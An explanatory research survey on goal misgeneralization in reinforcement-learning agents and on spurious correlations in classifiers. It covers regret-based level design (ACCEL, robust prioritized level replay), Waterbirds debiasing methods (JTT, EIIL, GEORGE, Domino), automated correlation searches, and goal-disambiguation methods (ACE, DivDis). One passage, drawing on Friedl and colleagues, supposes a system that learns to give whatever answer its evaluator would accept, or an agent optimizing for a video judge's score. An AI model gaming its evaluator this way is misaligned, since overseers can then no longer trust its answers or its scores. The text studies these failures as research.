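The study compared three training methods. Domain randomization trains the mouse on new levels drawn from the fixed mix. The other two are forms of unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm keeps changing the training levels to suit the current agent.

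Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. About two thirds of the time, it draws new levels from the same mix, lets the mouse attempt them without learning, estimates the mouse's regret on each one, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. The rest of the time, it trains the mouse on levels from the store, mostly high-regret ones, and updates their estimates. Once the mouse has mastered a level, that level's estimate falls and another level can replace it.

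The third method, ACCEL, also edits levels. After each round of training on stored levels, it copies those levels and makes 12 small random changes to each copy, such as adding a wall, removing one, or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the mouse's regret in the copies and keeps those with the highest regret. In the main experiments, the edits never changed whether the cheese was in the corner, whether it lay on the dish, or how many keys and chests there were, so ACCEL could make more versions of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

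Both methods depend on the maximum reward a mouse could earn in each level. One estimator takes the highest reward the mouse has earned there and subtracts its current average. The other calculates the exact maximum. In the cheese mazes, this means finding the shortest path to the cheese, and in the key maze it means checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The exact version stands in for a better estimator than researchers have for most tasks.

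### How rare the exceptions could be

In the first game, domain randomization reliably taught the mouse to go for the cheese only when about 10 percent of training levels were distinguishing. The threshold was also about 10 percent in the key maze, but only about 1 percent in the dish maze. Below these thresholds, the mice still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. They had learned the wrong goal rather than failed for lack of skill. In CoinRun, 2 percent had been enough to make a large difference.

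Choosing levels by regret worked with far fewer exceptions. In the corner maze, both regret methods succeeded with either estimator when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some combinations succeeded well below that. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. By a rough count from the published settings, it drew about 1.6 million levels from the mix in each cheese maze, so about 16 would have been distinguishing at the lowest share. Those few were enough because the mouse failed in them, so they stayed in the store, and ACCEL filled the store with similar levels.

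One in 1,000 of the red-door houses was an exception. If training in them worked as it did in these mazes, domain randomization would probably produce a door-seeker, whereas ACCEL with exact regret would produce a key-seeker.

Training longer with domain randomization was a poor substitute for the regret methods. In the dish maze, domain randomization slowly recovered at a share of 1 in 1,000 when the researchers trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret methods did after 200 million. The regret methods take more computing because they also run the mouse in levels it doesn't learn from. In the cheese mazes, they took about 80 minutes per run, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

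The dish experiment also tested how much salience matters. The mouse's input had one yes-or-no grid for the cheese and six identical ones for the dish, which made the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues cut the six dish grids to one, all the methods became fairly robust, including domain randomization at low shares. Adding copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail, even though the cheese and dish appeared together just as often, but it made little difference to the regret methods. Their robustness to salience is useful in generated worlds, where people may not know which features a network will learn most easily.

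None of the methods produced a perfect mouse. The researchers tested one trained mouse from each setting in the corner maze, with the cheese in each of 122 positions in the same layout. Some mice had blind spots, squares where they failed to reach the cheese. A real minimax policy wouldn't have these, since the adversary could put the cheese there.

### When estimated regret points the wrong way

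ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization in the key maze. The estimate depends on the mouse having once done well in a level, but distinguishing levels there have only three chests, so a mouse that gathers keys is unlikely to open them quickly by chance. The best reward seen in those levels stays low, and so does their estimated regret. In the other two games, the regret methods trained on distinguishing levels more often than chance, but with this estimator in the key maze they didn't. ACCEL also copies levels, which seems to have made its results worse by multiplying the levels that the biased estimate ranked highly.

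*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found problems with two other popular estimates of regret, using a simulated robot that finds its way around obstacles from distance readings. One, called MaxMC, is the best reward so far minus the reward that the robot's critic predicts. The other, positive value loss, measures how far rewards exceed the critic's predictions. Across 2,500 levels, ranging from always failed to always solved, MaxMC rose slightly with the robot's success rate, though regret should fall as success rises. Positive value loss was so noisy that it often favoured levels the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the critic was the cause, since it had to predict the robot's future rewards from a limited view.

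Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. It is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. Training on the highest-scoring levels, mixed with random ones, beat the standard regret methods in four sets of tasks. In the single-robot task, where they could screen out impossible levels and so measure regret closely, selecting levels by regret did equally well. This suggests that selecting by regret can work, and that the standard methods did worse because they estimated it poorly.

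A score that speeds up learning can still fail to reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. For example, an agent might head for red doors in a house where the key is on the kitchen table. The table below compares the scores this house would get, assuming that the best possible reward is 1 and that the critic always predicts 1 because it has learned to associate the door with reward.

| Score | Key beside the red door | Key on the table, never reached | Key on the table, reached by luck in 1 of 10 attempts |
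|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Best reward so far minus current average | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| MaxMC | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| p(1 − p) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

If the agent never reaches the key on the table, only exact regret ranks that house above one where the key is by the door. A few lucky successes correct the ranking given by the estimator in the second row and, to a lesser extent, by p(1 − p), but not by MaxMC. These results are calculated from the definitions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied selection by learnability, the property that p(1 − p) measures, as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

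Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on the levels where the agent earned least, which avoids estimating the maximum it could earn. The mice failed even in ordinary levels. In the corner maze, with most training mixes, about 80 percent of the stored levels were impossible because walls blocked the cheese, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary levels. A generator that sometimes left out the key would cause the same problem.

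How a generated world is made determines whether anyone can estimate the maximum. In a world made of code, a solver program like those of Szot and colleagues can show that a task has a solution. If the only reward is 1 for success, the maximum for a solvable task is 1, and the agent's regret is its failure rate. A Genie world comes with no such program. Developers could let a second agent attempt each level and treat its score as the maximum, but an agent trained in the same worlds might also look for red doors and fail in the same houses. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) continues the search for better estimates.

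### When the generator never breaks the link

If the mix contains no distinguishing levels, level replay cannot find any. ACCEL can succeed only if its edits can create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested four editing rules to see how much this ability matters.

The editing rule in the main experiments left the cheese in place. A second rule ended every set of edits by placing the cheese again, with the same chance of an unusual position as in the original mix. A third rule did this only some of the time, so about 35 percent of the copies kept the cheese where it was. Under the fourth rule, the last edit moved the cheese to a random position, regardless of the original mix. In the key maze, the corresponding edit switched at random between the two ratios of keys to chests.

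When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, only the fourth rule could create them. It filled the store with them and prevented the mouse from learning the wrong goal. This also worked with estimated regret.

When the mix contained a few distinguishing levels, the rule that left the cheese alone did best, followed by the third rule and then the second. The second rule could create exceptions but kept undoing them, because when it copied a maze with cheese in the middle, it usually put the cheese back in the corner. A video model might also undo edits to a scene, as Kang and colleagues' models did when they turned red squares back into balls. If a designer moved the key away from the red door in a starting image and the model drew it back near the door, ACCEL would keep losing the exceptions it found.

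The fourth rule didn't require knowing that mice prefer corners, but the researchers did have to make the cheese one of the things that could move. In a house made of code, a program could move each object in turn, even if nobody suspected that the doors mattered, and regret would show which moves made the agent fail. This comes close to finding a hidden correlation without a person looking at the worlds. It would still miss a correlation with something the program couldn't change, such as a furniture style built into every object the generator supplied.

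In another version of the corner maze, even the unusual levels followed a pattern, with cheese only within a small square around the corner. The regret methods still picked out these levels and sometimes taught the mouse to find cheese anywhere in the maze, while domain randomization failed for every size of square. Unusual levels can therefore help without covering every case, but success that happens only sometimes is weaker than the theorem's guarantee, which covers only levels that the adversary can choose.

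Searching for rare exceptions takes far more compute in a video than in a grid maze. If one generated house in 100,000 breaks the link and each attempt lasts a minute, finding one takes on average 100,000 minutes of play, or about 69 days. The developer can run many worlds at once but has to pay for all of them.

### When the reward is wrong in rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that distinguishing levels have the correct reward. If a model that judges video gave a door-seeking agent a reward of 0.8 out of 1 for stopping beside an empty red door, the measured regret would be at most 0.2, and the algorithm might never select that house.

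The judge could also make the opposite error and sometimes overlook a key in the agent's hand. An agent that finds the key every time would then earn 1 in some attempts and 0 in others, so its best reward would be well above its average. The estimated regret would stay high however well the agent behaved, and the store could fill with houses where the judge makes this error.

Neither problem arose in the mazes, where the reward was exact. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behaviour there. This approach may suit generated worlds better than trusting a judge whose scores people have checked only on typical scenes.

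### Levels that nobody can master

Regret can also stay high because the agent lacks information. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze that has a goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm has the goal, and it earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. The best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and training can't reduce it.

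The other levels are ordinary mazes, where the agent can see enough to learn but the reward is at most 0.9. A regret-maximizing algorithm keeps choosing the T-mazes even after the agent has nothing left to learn from them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Level replay with exact regret trained agents almost entirely on T-mazes, and they did poorly in ordinary mazes. In a second game, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The algorithm trained it almost exclusively on levels that hid the answer, and the agent never learned to pull the correct lever when the answer was visible.

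Stagnation also weakens the protection against wrong goals. If T-mazes set the worst-case regret at 1, a door-seeker with a regret of 1 in a few unusual houses is no worse by that standard than a perfect key-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their second theorem to agents that can't see everything. In this version, the limit on the agent's shortfall rises from ε to ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable regret on the levels the agent meets after deployment. With T-mazes in training and fully solvable houses afterwards, g is 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Their mazes avoided this problem because the mouse always saw the whole grid. But an agent in a generated house sees one room at a time, and may have to guess which drawer holds the key before the session ends.

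Beukman and colleagues offer a remedy called ReMiDi. It first trains on the levels with the highest regret, then starts a new store of levels, excluding any that the agent can't tell apart from the earlier ones. In the new levels, it changes the agent's behaviour only in situations that couldn't have arisen before, which protects what the agent has already learned. ReMiDi's agents learned ordinary mazes better and pulled the right lever every time they could see it. The method requires knowing which observations each level can produce, which is easy in a small grid and much harder in a video.

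Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to produce stagnation, and they report that it hadn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that crude estimates of regret don't single out the impossible guesses as consistently. More accurate estimates would help find distinguishing levels but could also make stagnation more common.

### Regret inside learned world models

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel and colleagues combined level replay with a learned world model, a video model trained on recordings from 200 levels of each of seven games. A "level" for replay was a recorded starting situation and a number of steps to imagine. Half the time, the program tried a random start, and otherwise it replayed starts with high scores. Agents trained this way earned more reward in new levels of the real games than agents trained from random starts in the same world model. The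 average rose from 5.36 to 6.20 in CoinRun and from 4.62 to 5.41 in a maze game.

These gains show improved skill but not which goal the agents learned, because the test levels came from the same games as the training levels. In CoinRun, replay can only select from recorded starts, all of which have the coin at the end of the level.

The score could also miss a distinguishing level, if there were one, because Güzel and colleagues count only positive surprises, where the outcome is better than the critic predicted. If the critic predicts a reward at the end of the level but the agent finds no coin there, the surprise is negative and counts as zero. A flaw in the learned reward model that rewarded the agent for nothing would produce a positive surprise, at least until the critic learned to predict that reward. The experiments tested neither case, but both follow from the formula.

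Others use regret to improve the world model itself. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* connects an agent's worst-case regret across environments to the model's largest error in any of them, which is a reason to collect data where the model predicts worst. In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find such errors in a model of Minecraft. The policy acts in the real game, the model predicts the results of the same actions, and the policy earns reward when the prediction is wrong. The model then trains on these failures, with priority given to those it still gets wrong.

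The policy had to stay close to the way people play. With a weak penalty for straying, it learned to swing the camera wildly, which produced large prediction errors but taught the model little of use. Compared with the same amount of further training on ordinary play, the method with stronger penalties reduced prediction errors by about 2 percent on three new building tasks and by about 6 percent on difficult sequences found by other versions of the policy. Güzel and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

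*PROWL* uses "regret" differently, to mean the gap between the model's prediction and the real game. If a model of real houses put keys beside red doors exactly as often as real houses do, it would have no such gap, no matter how strongly the pairing misled an agent. *PROWL* also needs a real game to compare with, which Genie's invented worlds lack.

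## Finding spurious correlations without labels: Waterbirds and its successors

Choosing levels by regret can break a spurious correlation that nobody has identified, but the developer still doesn't learn what the correlation was. Researchers who study image classifiers have looked for such correlations more directly, by searching a dataset or a model trained on it. Their standard test is Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures.

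### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A classifier must tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95 percent of the landbirds in front of forest. Only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land.

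Bird type and background divide the pictures into four groups. A classifier trained in the ordinary way got 97.3 percent of new pictures right when the groups appeared in the same proportions as in training, but only 60.0 percent in its worst group. Researchers compare methods on Waterbirds by this second number, the worst-group accuracy.

The same classifier got every training picture right, so it had presumably memorized the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO, a method that trains on whichever group currently has the highest average error. It worked much better when they also stopped training early, before the network could memorize the pictures, which raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0 percent. But group DRO needs group labels, which here mark the background of every training picture, and a developer would add them only after suspecting that the classifier relied on the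 background.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found a way to do without group labels on the training set. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for a limited time, and list the training pictures that it gets wrong.
2. Train a second classifier on the same pictures, but repeat each listed picture many times.

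The first classifier tends to rely on the background, an easy cue, so images with misleading backgrounds are much more common among its mistakes than in the training set. On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes included 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1 percent of the list, compared with 1.2 percent of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for ordinary training and 91.4 percent for group DRO with full labels.

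Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, also start from a first model, but their method, EIIL, looks for inconsistency in that model's predictions. Among the pictures that the model gives an 80 percent chance of showing a waterbird, about 80 percent should show one on either background if the model relies on the bird. If it relies on the background, the share will differ greatly between the pictures where bird and background match and those where they don't.

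EIIL doesn't know about backgrounds, so it searches for the division into two groups, e₁ and e₂, that most strongly violates

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂].

Here y is the true label, Φ(x) is what the model computes from picture x, and h is any value of Φ(x). For a model that uses only backgrounds, putting pictures whose background matches the bird in one group and mismatched pictures in the other produces the strongest violation. EIIL then trains a new classifier as if these groups were the real ones. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3 to 78.7 percent, compared with 84.6 percent for group DRO with the real group labels.

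Both methods need a first model that relies on the spurious cue. Creager and colleagues tested this with coloured digits, where they could control whether an ordinary classifier learned the colour or the shape. When the classifier learned the shape, which was the right feature, it did well by itself and EIIL failed.

### Clustering what a model has learned

A classifier may also represent the exceptions differently from other pictures of the same class. If it does much worse on waterbirds on land than on other waterbirds, its internal responses to the two must differ to some degree. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference in a method called GEORGE. GEORGE trains an ordinary classifier and records the activity in its second-to-last layer for each picture. It then clusters these records within each class, choosing the number of clusters automatically,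 and group DRO treats the clusters as groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3 to 76.2 percent.

GEORGE also found groups that its users hadn't labelled. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, 48 percent of the benign examples contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE's clusters separated these images from the rest and, in 70 percent of runs, also separated a set of harder benign lesions, at least 77 percent of which had needed a biopsy. The classifier performed worse on these harder cases, which couldn't be seen from its overall score.

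Clusters don't come with names, so *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP and similar models to name them. It groups pictures that such a model represents similarly and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. It then searches thousands of phrases for the one that the model matches most closely to each group. In 1,235 tests with known weak groups, Domino found 36 percent of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images with a spurious correlation, its top-ranked phrase was correct 41 percent of the time.

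Simply sorting pictures by their true label and the classifier's answer found the groups caused by spurious correlations more accurately than Domino's much more complex grouping step. With this method, all the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds would form one group. Once a model has learned a strong spurious cue, its mistakes already reveal a lot, provided the data contain examples it gets wrong.

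### The labels that remained

All of these methods have settings that someone has to choose, such as how long to train the first model. Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by measuring worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set with group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent. The table compares the results on Waterbirds, in percent.

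| Method | Group labels used to choose settings | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Yes | 72.6 | 86.7 |
| JTT | No | – | 62.5 |
| EIIL | Indirectly, through settings borrowed from earlier work | 60.3 | 78.7 |
| GEORGE | No | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| GEORGE, more balanced validation set | No | 60.7 | 83.3 |

Group labels in the validation set also helped ordinary training reach 72.6 percent. Without these labels, JTT did about as badly as the ordinary classifiers in the other two studies.

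JTT needed few such labels, reaching 86.9 percent with 119 labelled validation pictures and 76.0 percent with half as many. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone must know about the correlation to label even a small set. Sagawa and colleagues also deliberately balanced the backgrounds in the validation set, and they warn that tuning would be harder and noisier on a set with the same skew as the training data. GEORGE is the best evidence that tuning can work without group labels, but it too did better when the validation set contained more exceptions.

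This dependence persists in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which selects its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The paper also reports that a rival method, PDE, lost about 34.7 percent of its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species among the exceptions changed. A classifier can therefore learn to handle the exceptions it has seen without learning to ignore the background.

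### Two explanations for the same data

Even an unlimited supply of pictures may not show which feature is spurious. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with two features that each match a label only some of the time. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pictures of digits, each picture has a shape, a colour and a label of 0 or 1. Shape and colour both match the label in 6,375 pictures, only shape matches in 1,125, only colour in 2,125, and neither in 375. Shape therefore matches the label 75 percent of the time and colour 85 percent.

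Two different processes could have produced these pictures:

- The shape determines the label, with errors in 25 percent of cases. The colour is spurious. It follows the label 80 percent of the time in one half of the collection and 90 percent in the other.
- The colour determines the label, with errors in 15 percent of cases. The shape is spurious. It follows the label 80 percent of the time in one half and 70 percent in the other.

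In both cases, both features match the label with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, and the other three combinations of right and wrong are also equally common. An algorithm given only the 10,000 pictures and their labels therefore can't tell the two processes apart. If someone had recorded which half each picture came from, the real cause could be identified as the feature that is equally reliable in both halves.

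Lin and colleagues prove that for any mixed collection of this kind in which spurious features carry information about the label, another process with different real and spurious features could have produced the same data. A method that succeeds without further information must therefore rely on an assumption, such as that networks learn the spurious feature first. In their tests, EIIL scored 67.2 percent on the coloured digits and 17.8 percent on a mirror-image collection where colour was the real cause. A method told which part of the collection each picture came from scored 66.4 and 84.7 percent.

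They suggest using extra information that is often easy to record, such as the time or place of each observation. For generated worlds, this could be the prompt or the version of the generator. This would help only if the spurious correlation were stronger for some prompts than for others. If every prompt produced keys beside red doors equally often, grouping the houses by prompt would not reveal the correlation.

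A designer of training levels has an advantage over Lin and colleagues' algorithm because she knows that the intended goal is the key, not the door. She only has to find out which other features correlate with the key. She could lose part of this advantage if a model judges success from video. If that model relies on red doors, the door could predict the reward better than the key does, much as colour predicts the label better than shape in the first process above.

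### Asking a model to suggest the cause

By 2025, researchers were asking general AI models to suggest possible spurious features. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong from a set of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, then narrowed them down in three steps.

GPT-4o examined each error and suggested features that might have caused it. It attributed 1,717 errors to a spurious correlation. Two members of the team then reviewed all of these cases, corrected the suggested features and kept 194, rejecting about 89 percent.

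The last step was a counterfactual check. Suppose a model had said that it was raining because someone in a sunny scene held an umbrella. GPT-4o would describe two sunny scenes, one with an umbrella and one without, and an image generator would draw ten pictures of each. People checked that the pictures matched the descriptions. Three models then answered the original question about all twenty pictures. A case passed if at least one model was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with an umbrella.

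Only 124 of the 194 cases passed, so more than a third of the explanations that both GPT-4o and the reviewers had accepted failed the check. Some of those that passed may also be false. If a feature made no difference and a model got half of the pictures right, chance would produce a gap of at least 30 points about 13 percent of the time. If three models made independent errors, at least one would show such a gap about 35 percent of the time. These rates are a worst case, since chance gaps are rarer when models are more accurate.

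This process still needed people to review the features and the pictures. It also needed the correct answers that came with the original questions, because without them there would have been no errors to collect. For an agent, the reward could serve as the correct answers, but only in levels where the agent fails.

Yang and colleagues also found that a model could learn to resist correlations it hadn't trained on. They trained a small Qwen model on pictures of some of the misleading features and tested it on original questions involving others. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2 to 67.2 percent, which suggests that it had previously benefited from some of the misleading features. If agents behave the same way, training in levels that break many known correlations might protect them against unknown ones but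 make them perform worse in ordinary levels. None of the maze or robot experiments described so far tested this.

### Automatic searches in 2026

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for unexpected preferences in models that rank images by how well they fit a word. One model captions every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects, descriptions and settings that the captions mention. The program then compares how often each feature appears among the top-ranked images with how often it appears in the whole collection.

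For example, among the portraits one model ranked highest for the word "person", smiling was 12.3 percentage points more common than in the whole collection. Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second set of portraits, and 14 of the 15 results that could be compared went in the same direction.

The captions don't have to be very accurate. Let α be the chance that a caption mentions a feature that is present, and β the chance that it mentions one that is absent. The measured difference is then, on average,

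measured difference = (α − β) × true difference.

If captions mention a red door in 60 percent of the pictures that have one and in 10 percent of those that don't, a true difference of 20 percentage points in how often red doors appear in two groups of pictures will look like 10. The direction of the difference will still be right as long as captions mention a red door more often when the picture has one than when it doesn't.

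This proof assumes that the captioner makes the same kinds of errors in both sets of pictures. A developer could adapt the method to generated houses by comparing views near the key with views elsewhere, but the assumption might then fail. CLIP recognized objects better when they were beside objects they usually appear with, and a captioner with the same weakness might be more likely to identify a red door when a key is also in view. The comparison could then show a link that the houses don't contain.

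In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) search inside the network, so they don't depend on captions. They train a second, more interpretable network to imitate part of an image model's computation. Each of its units tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as wheels or a grid pattern. The connections between units show which concepts the image model uses to detect others. A program can compare the strength of a connection with how often the two units are active together, and so flag possible shortcuts without human annotation.

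These connections seem to matter to the model's decisions. When Chen and colleagues disabled the ten most important concepts for each of 50 kinds of object, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60 to 22 percent, while disabling random concepts did no harm. The search is automatic, but a person or another model still has to interpret the results. Chen and colleagues work out what a unit responds to by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

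### From pictures to agents

JTT, EIIL, GEORGE and Domino were tested on classifiers. The first obstacle to using them on agents is that a wrong goal produces errors only in levels that break the spurious correlation. If every key is beside a red door, an agent that seeks red doors never fails because of that goal, so JTT's list of errors contains no useful level and EIIL finds no inconsistency. GEORGE could cluster the agent's internal states, but no cluster would contain a key without a red door. High regret can also signal a broken correlation but has the same limitation.

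The signal is also weak when exceptions are very rare. In the example of the 1,000 red-door houses, only one has its key on a kitchen table. If the door-seeker also failed in 5 percent of the other houses because it got lost or ran out of time, JTT's list would contain about 51 houses, and only one would be informative. Repeating each listed house 50 times would raise the exception's share of training from 0.1 to about 1.4 percent. That might be enough in a game like the dish maze, where domain randomization needed about 1 percent, but not in the corner maze, where it needed about 10. All 50 copies would also be the same house, so the agent could memorize the way to that kitchen table, just as the bird classifier apparently memorized its exceptions.

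Late rewards make failures harder to interpret. A bird picture has one answer and one label, but an agent may make hundreds of moves before it receives a single reward of 0. A developer would need a record of what the agent did to tell whether it went to the wrong object, chose a bad route or dropped the key.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) uses such records to study language-model agents that store past experiences and consult them later. Its program divides each attempt into steps and records the request, the contents of the memory, the agent's reasoning and its response. It looks for pairs of variables that are statistically related although neither causes the other. In a household game, for instance, tasks that involve heating food bring up memories of microwaves and require the agent to go to the microwave. The agent can learn to go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one, whatever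 the current task is.

Memory made these agents both more capable and more easily misled. With one memory system, a Qwen model's success rate in the household game rose from 51.9 to 76.3 percent. But in tests built around correlations whose common cause was missing from the records, the model's rate of spurious reasoning also rose, from 7.3 to 61.8 percent. These correlations were the most misleading kind in most of the paper's tests.

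### Sixty-one false alarms

Testing every pair of features for correlation produces many false alarms. Suppose a captioner identifies 50 features in a set of generated houses, such as keys, red doors, rugs and lamps, which make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. A test at the usual 5 percent level flags an unrelated pair one time in twenty, so even if no two features were linked, testing every pair would produce about 61 false alarms (1,225 × 0.05). A real correlation between keys and red doors would be mixed in with false alarms like these. Testing groups of three features would require 19,600 tests and produce about 980 false alarms.

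The developer can shorten the list in several ways. If she tests only pairs that include the key, she runs 49 tests and should expect two or three false alarms. She can also divide the 5 percent by the number of tests. With 1,225 pairs, each would have to pass at a level of about 0.00004, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 percent. A link found in 999 of 1,000 houses could still pass easily, unless red doors were almost as common everywhere else, but a weaker link might need many more houses. SPELUNKA tests each feature separately at the 5 percent level, but usually also requires a difference of at least 5 percentage points.

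Another remedy is to retest the 61 false alarms on a fresh batch of houses, which are easy to generate. About three would remain, and a third batch would probably remove those. Real links would survive because the same generator would keep producing them.

Many real links are harmless, however. Stoves are usually in kitchens and pillows on beds, and no statistical correction will remove these links. With a million houses, even a very weak link would pass a strict significance test. Ranking the links by strength would help only partly, because agents can prefer one of two equally reliable cues. The developer would have to test the agent as well as the data to find out which links matter.

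Running more tests won't reveal a feature that isn't among the 50. A caption might mention a key, a door and a lamp but not that the key is always in the second room on the left, or that the floor near it has a faint shimmer. SPELUNKA also ignores any feature that appears fewer than ten times in a collection. Methods that search inside a network don't need a word for the feature, but the network they examine must respond to it. If the developer examines an ordinary image model instead of the agent, she could miss a cue that only the agent has learned to use.

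## Test worlds that pull candidate goals apart

To find out whether an agent is pursuing the key or the red door, a designer can build a new house with the key at one end of the hall and a red door at the other, and see which way the agent goes. Searching a million houses for suspicious correlations can produce a long list without showing which goal the agent learned.

### Why training behaviour can't settle the question

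Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of levels available for training. The red-door houses meet this definition once the designer removes the one house with its key on the kitchen table, because every best way to reach the key is then also a best way to reach the red door.

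Their lemma assumes that training may produce any agent that is optimal in the training levels, and that in some other level, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues red doors perfectly everywhere. In the training houses, its behavior is also optimal for reaching keys, so training may produce it. In a house where the key and the red door are apart, it walks to the door. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues required training to tolerate a small amount of error, but this lemma holds even if training tolerates none. Like the theorem, it shows only that training can produce the door-seeking agent, not how likely that is.

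Friedl and colleagues, who were mainly interested in honesty, consider an AI system that answers questions and an evaluator that marks the answers. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the system may learn to give whatever answer the evaluator would accept, which will be wrong wherever the evaluator is wrong. The same argument applies when a model scores videos of an agent, as in SIMA 2's training. "Produce a video that the judge will score highly" is then a candidate goal, and it doesn't correspond to any object in the house.

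An agent's behaviour in several different environments reveals more about its goal than its behaviour in one. In a single environment, several reward functions remain possible even when the optimal behaviour is known perfectly. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant for agents that are also rewarded for keeping their choices somewhat random.

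### Two reward functions for CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues used this kind of extra evidence to repair an agent. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is proprietary, so their paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it forms its hypotheses.

The agent trained on the same scale as in the CoinRun experiments by Langosco and colleagues, with the coin always at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward information. It moved mostly to the right and saved pictures from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these pictures with situations that had or hadn't earned a reward in training, and produced two candidate reward functions that agree in the training levels. One rewards reaching the right-hand end and the other rewards getting the coin.

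A person chose between the two reward functions by looking at two pictures, one scored highly by each function, and picking the picture that showed success. This choice provided one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function in place of the real reward.

The resulting agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of 50,000 test levels, up from the ordinary agent's 59.13 percent. In the level where the ordinary agent jumped against the end wall forever, the ACE agent went back for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent, which skipped the human choice and was rewarded with the average of the two functions. It collected 65.42 percent of the coins.

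The ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Armstrong and colleagues don't give a score for an agent trained with the true reward in the same levels, so it's unclear how many of those misses came from a lack of skill. They were also testing their own method on just one game with a well-known flaw.

The human contribution was also more than one bit, because somebody had to supply 50 levels in which the coin had moved. The designer of the red-door houses would need houses with the key away from the door, and her generator almost never produces them.

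### Classifiers trained to disagree

DivDis, a published method for classifiers, works in a similar way (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022, *Diversify and Disambiguate*). It trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. All the heads must classify the labelled training pictures correctly, but on a second, unlabelled set of pictures their predictions must be statistically independent.

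DivDis measures the relation between two heads' answers, a and b, by their mutual information:

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Suppose each head classifies half of the unlabelled pictures as "waterbird". If the heads always agree, I is 1 bit. If they agree on half of the pictures, in no particular pattern, I is 0. If they always disagree, I is 1 bit again, because a head that reverses the other's labels relies on the same feature. Training pushes I towards 0, so one head can end up using the bird and the other the background. Another term discourages a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

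DivDis then finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most. A person labels a few of them, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels. In one test, a heat map of a single training picture was enough to choose between the heads, because it showed which part of the picture each head relied on.

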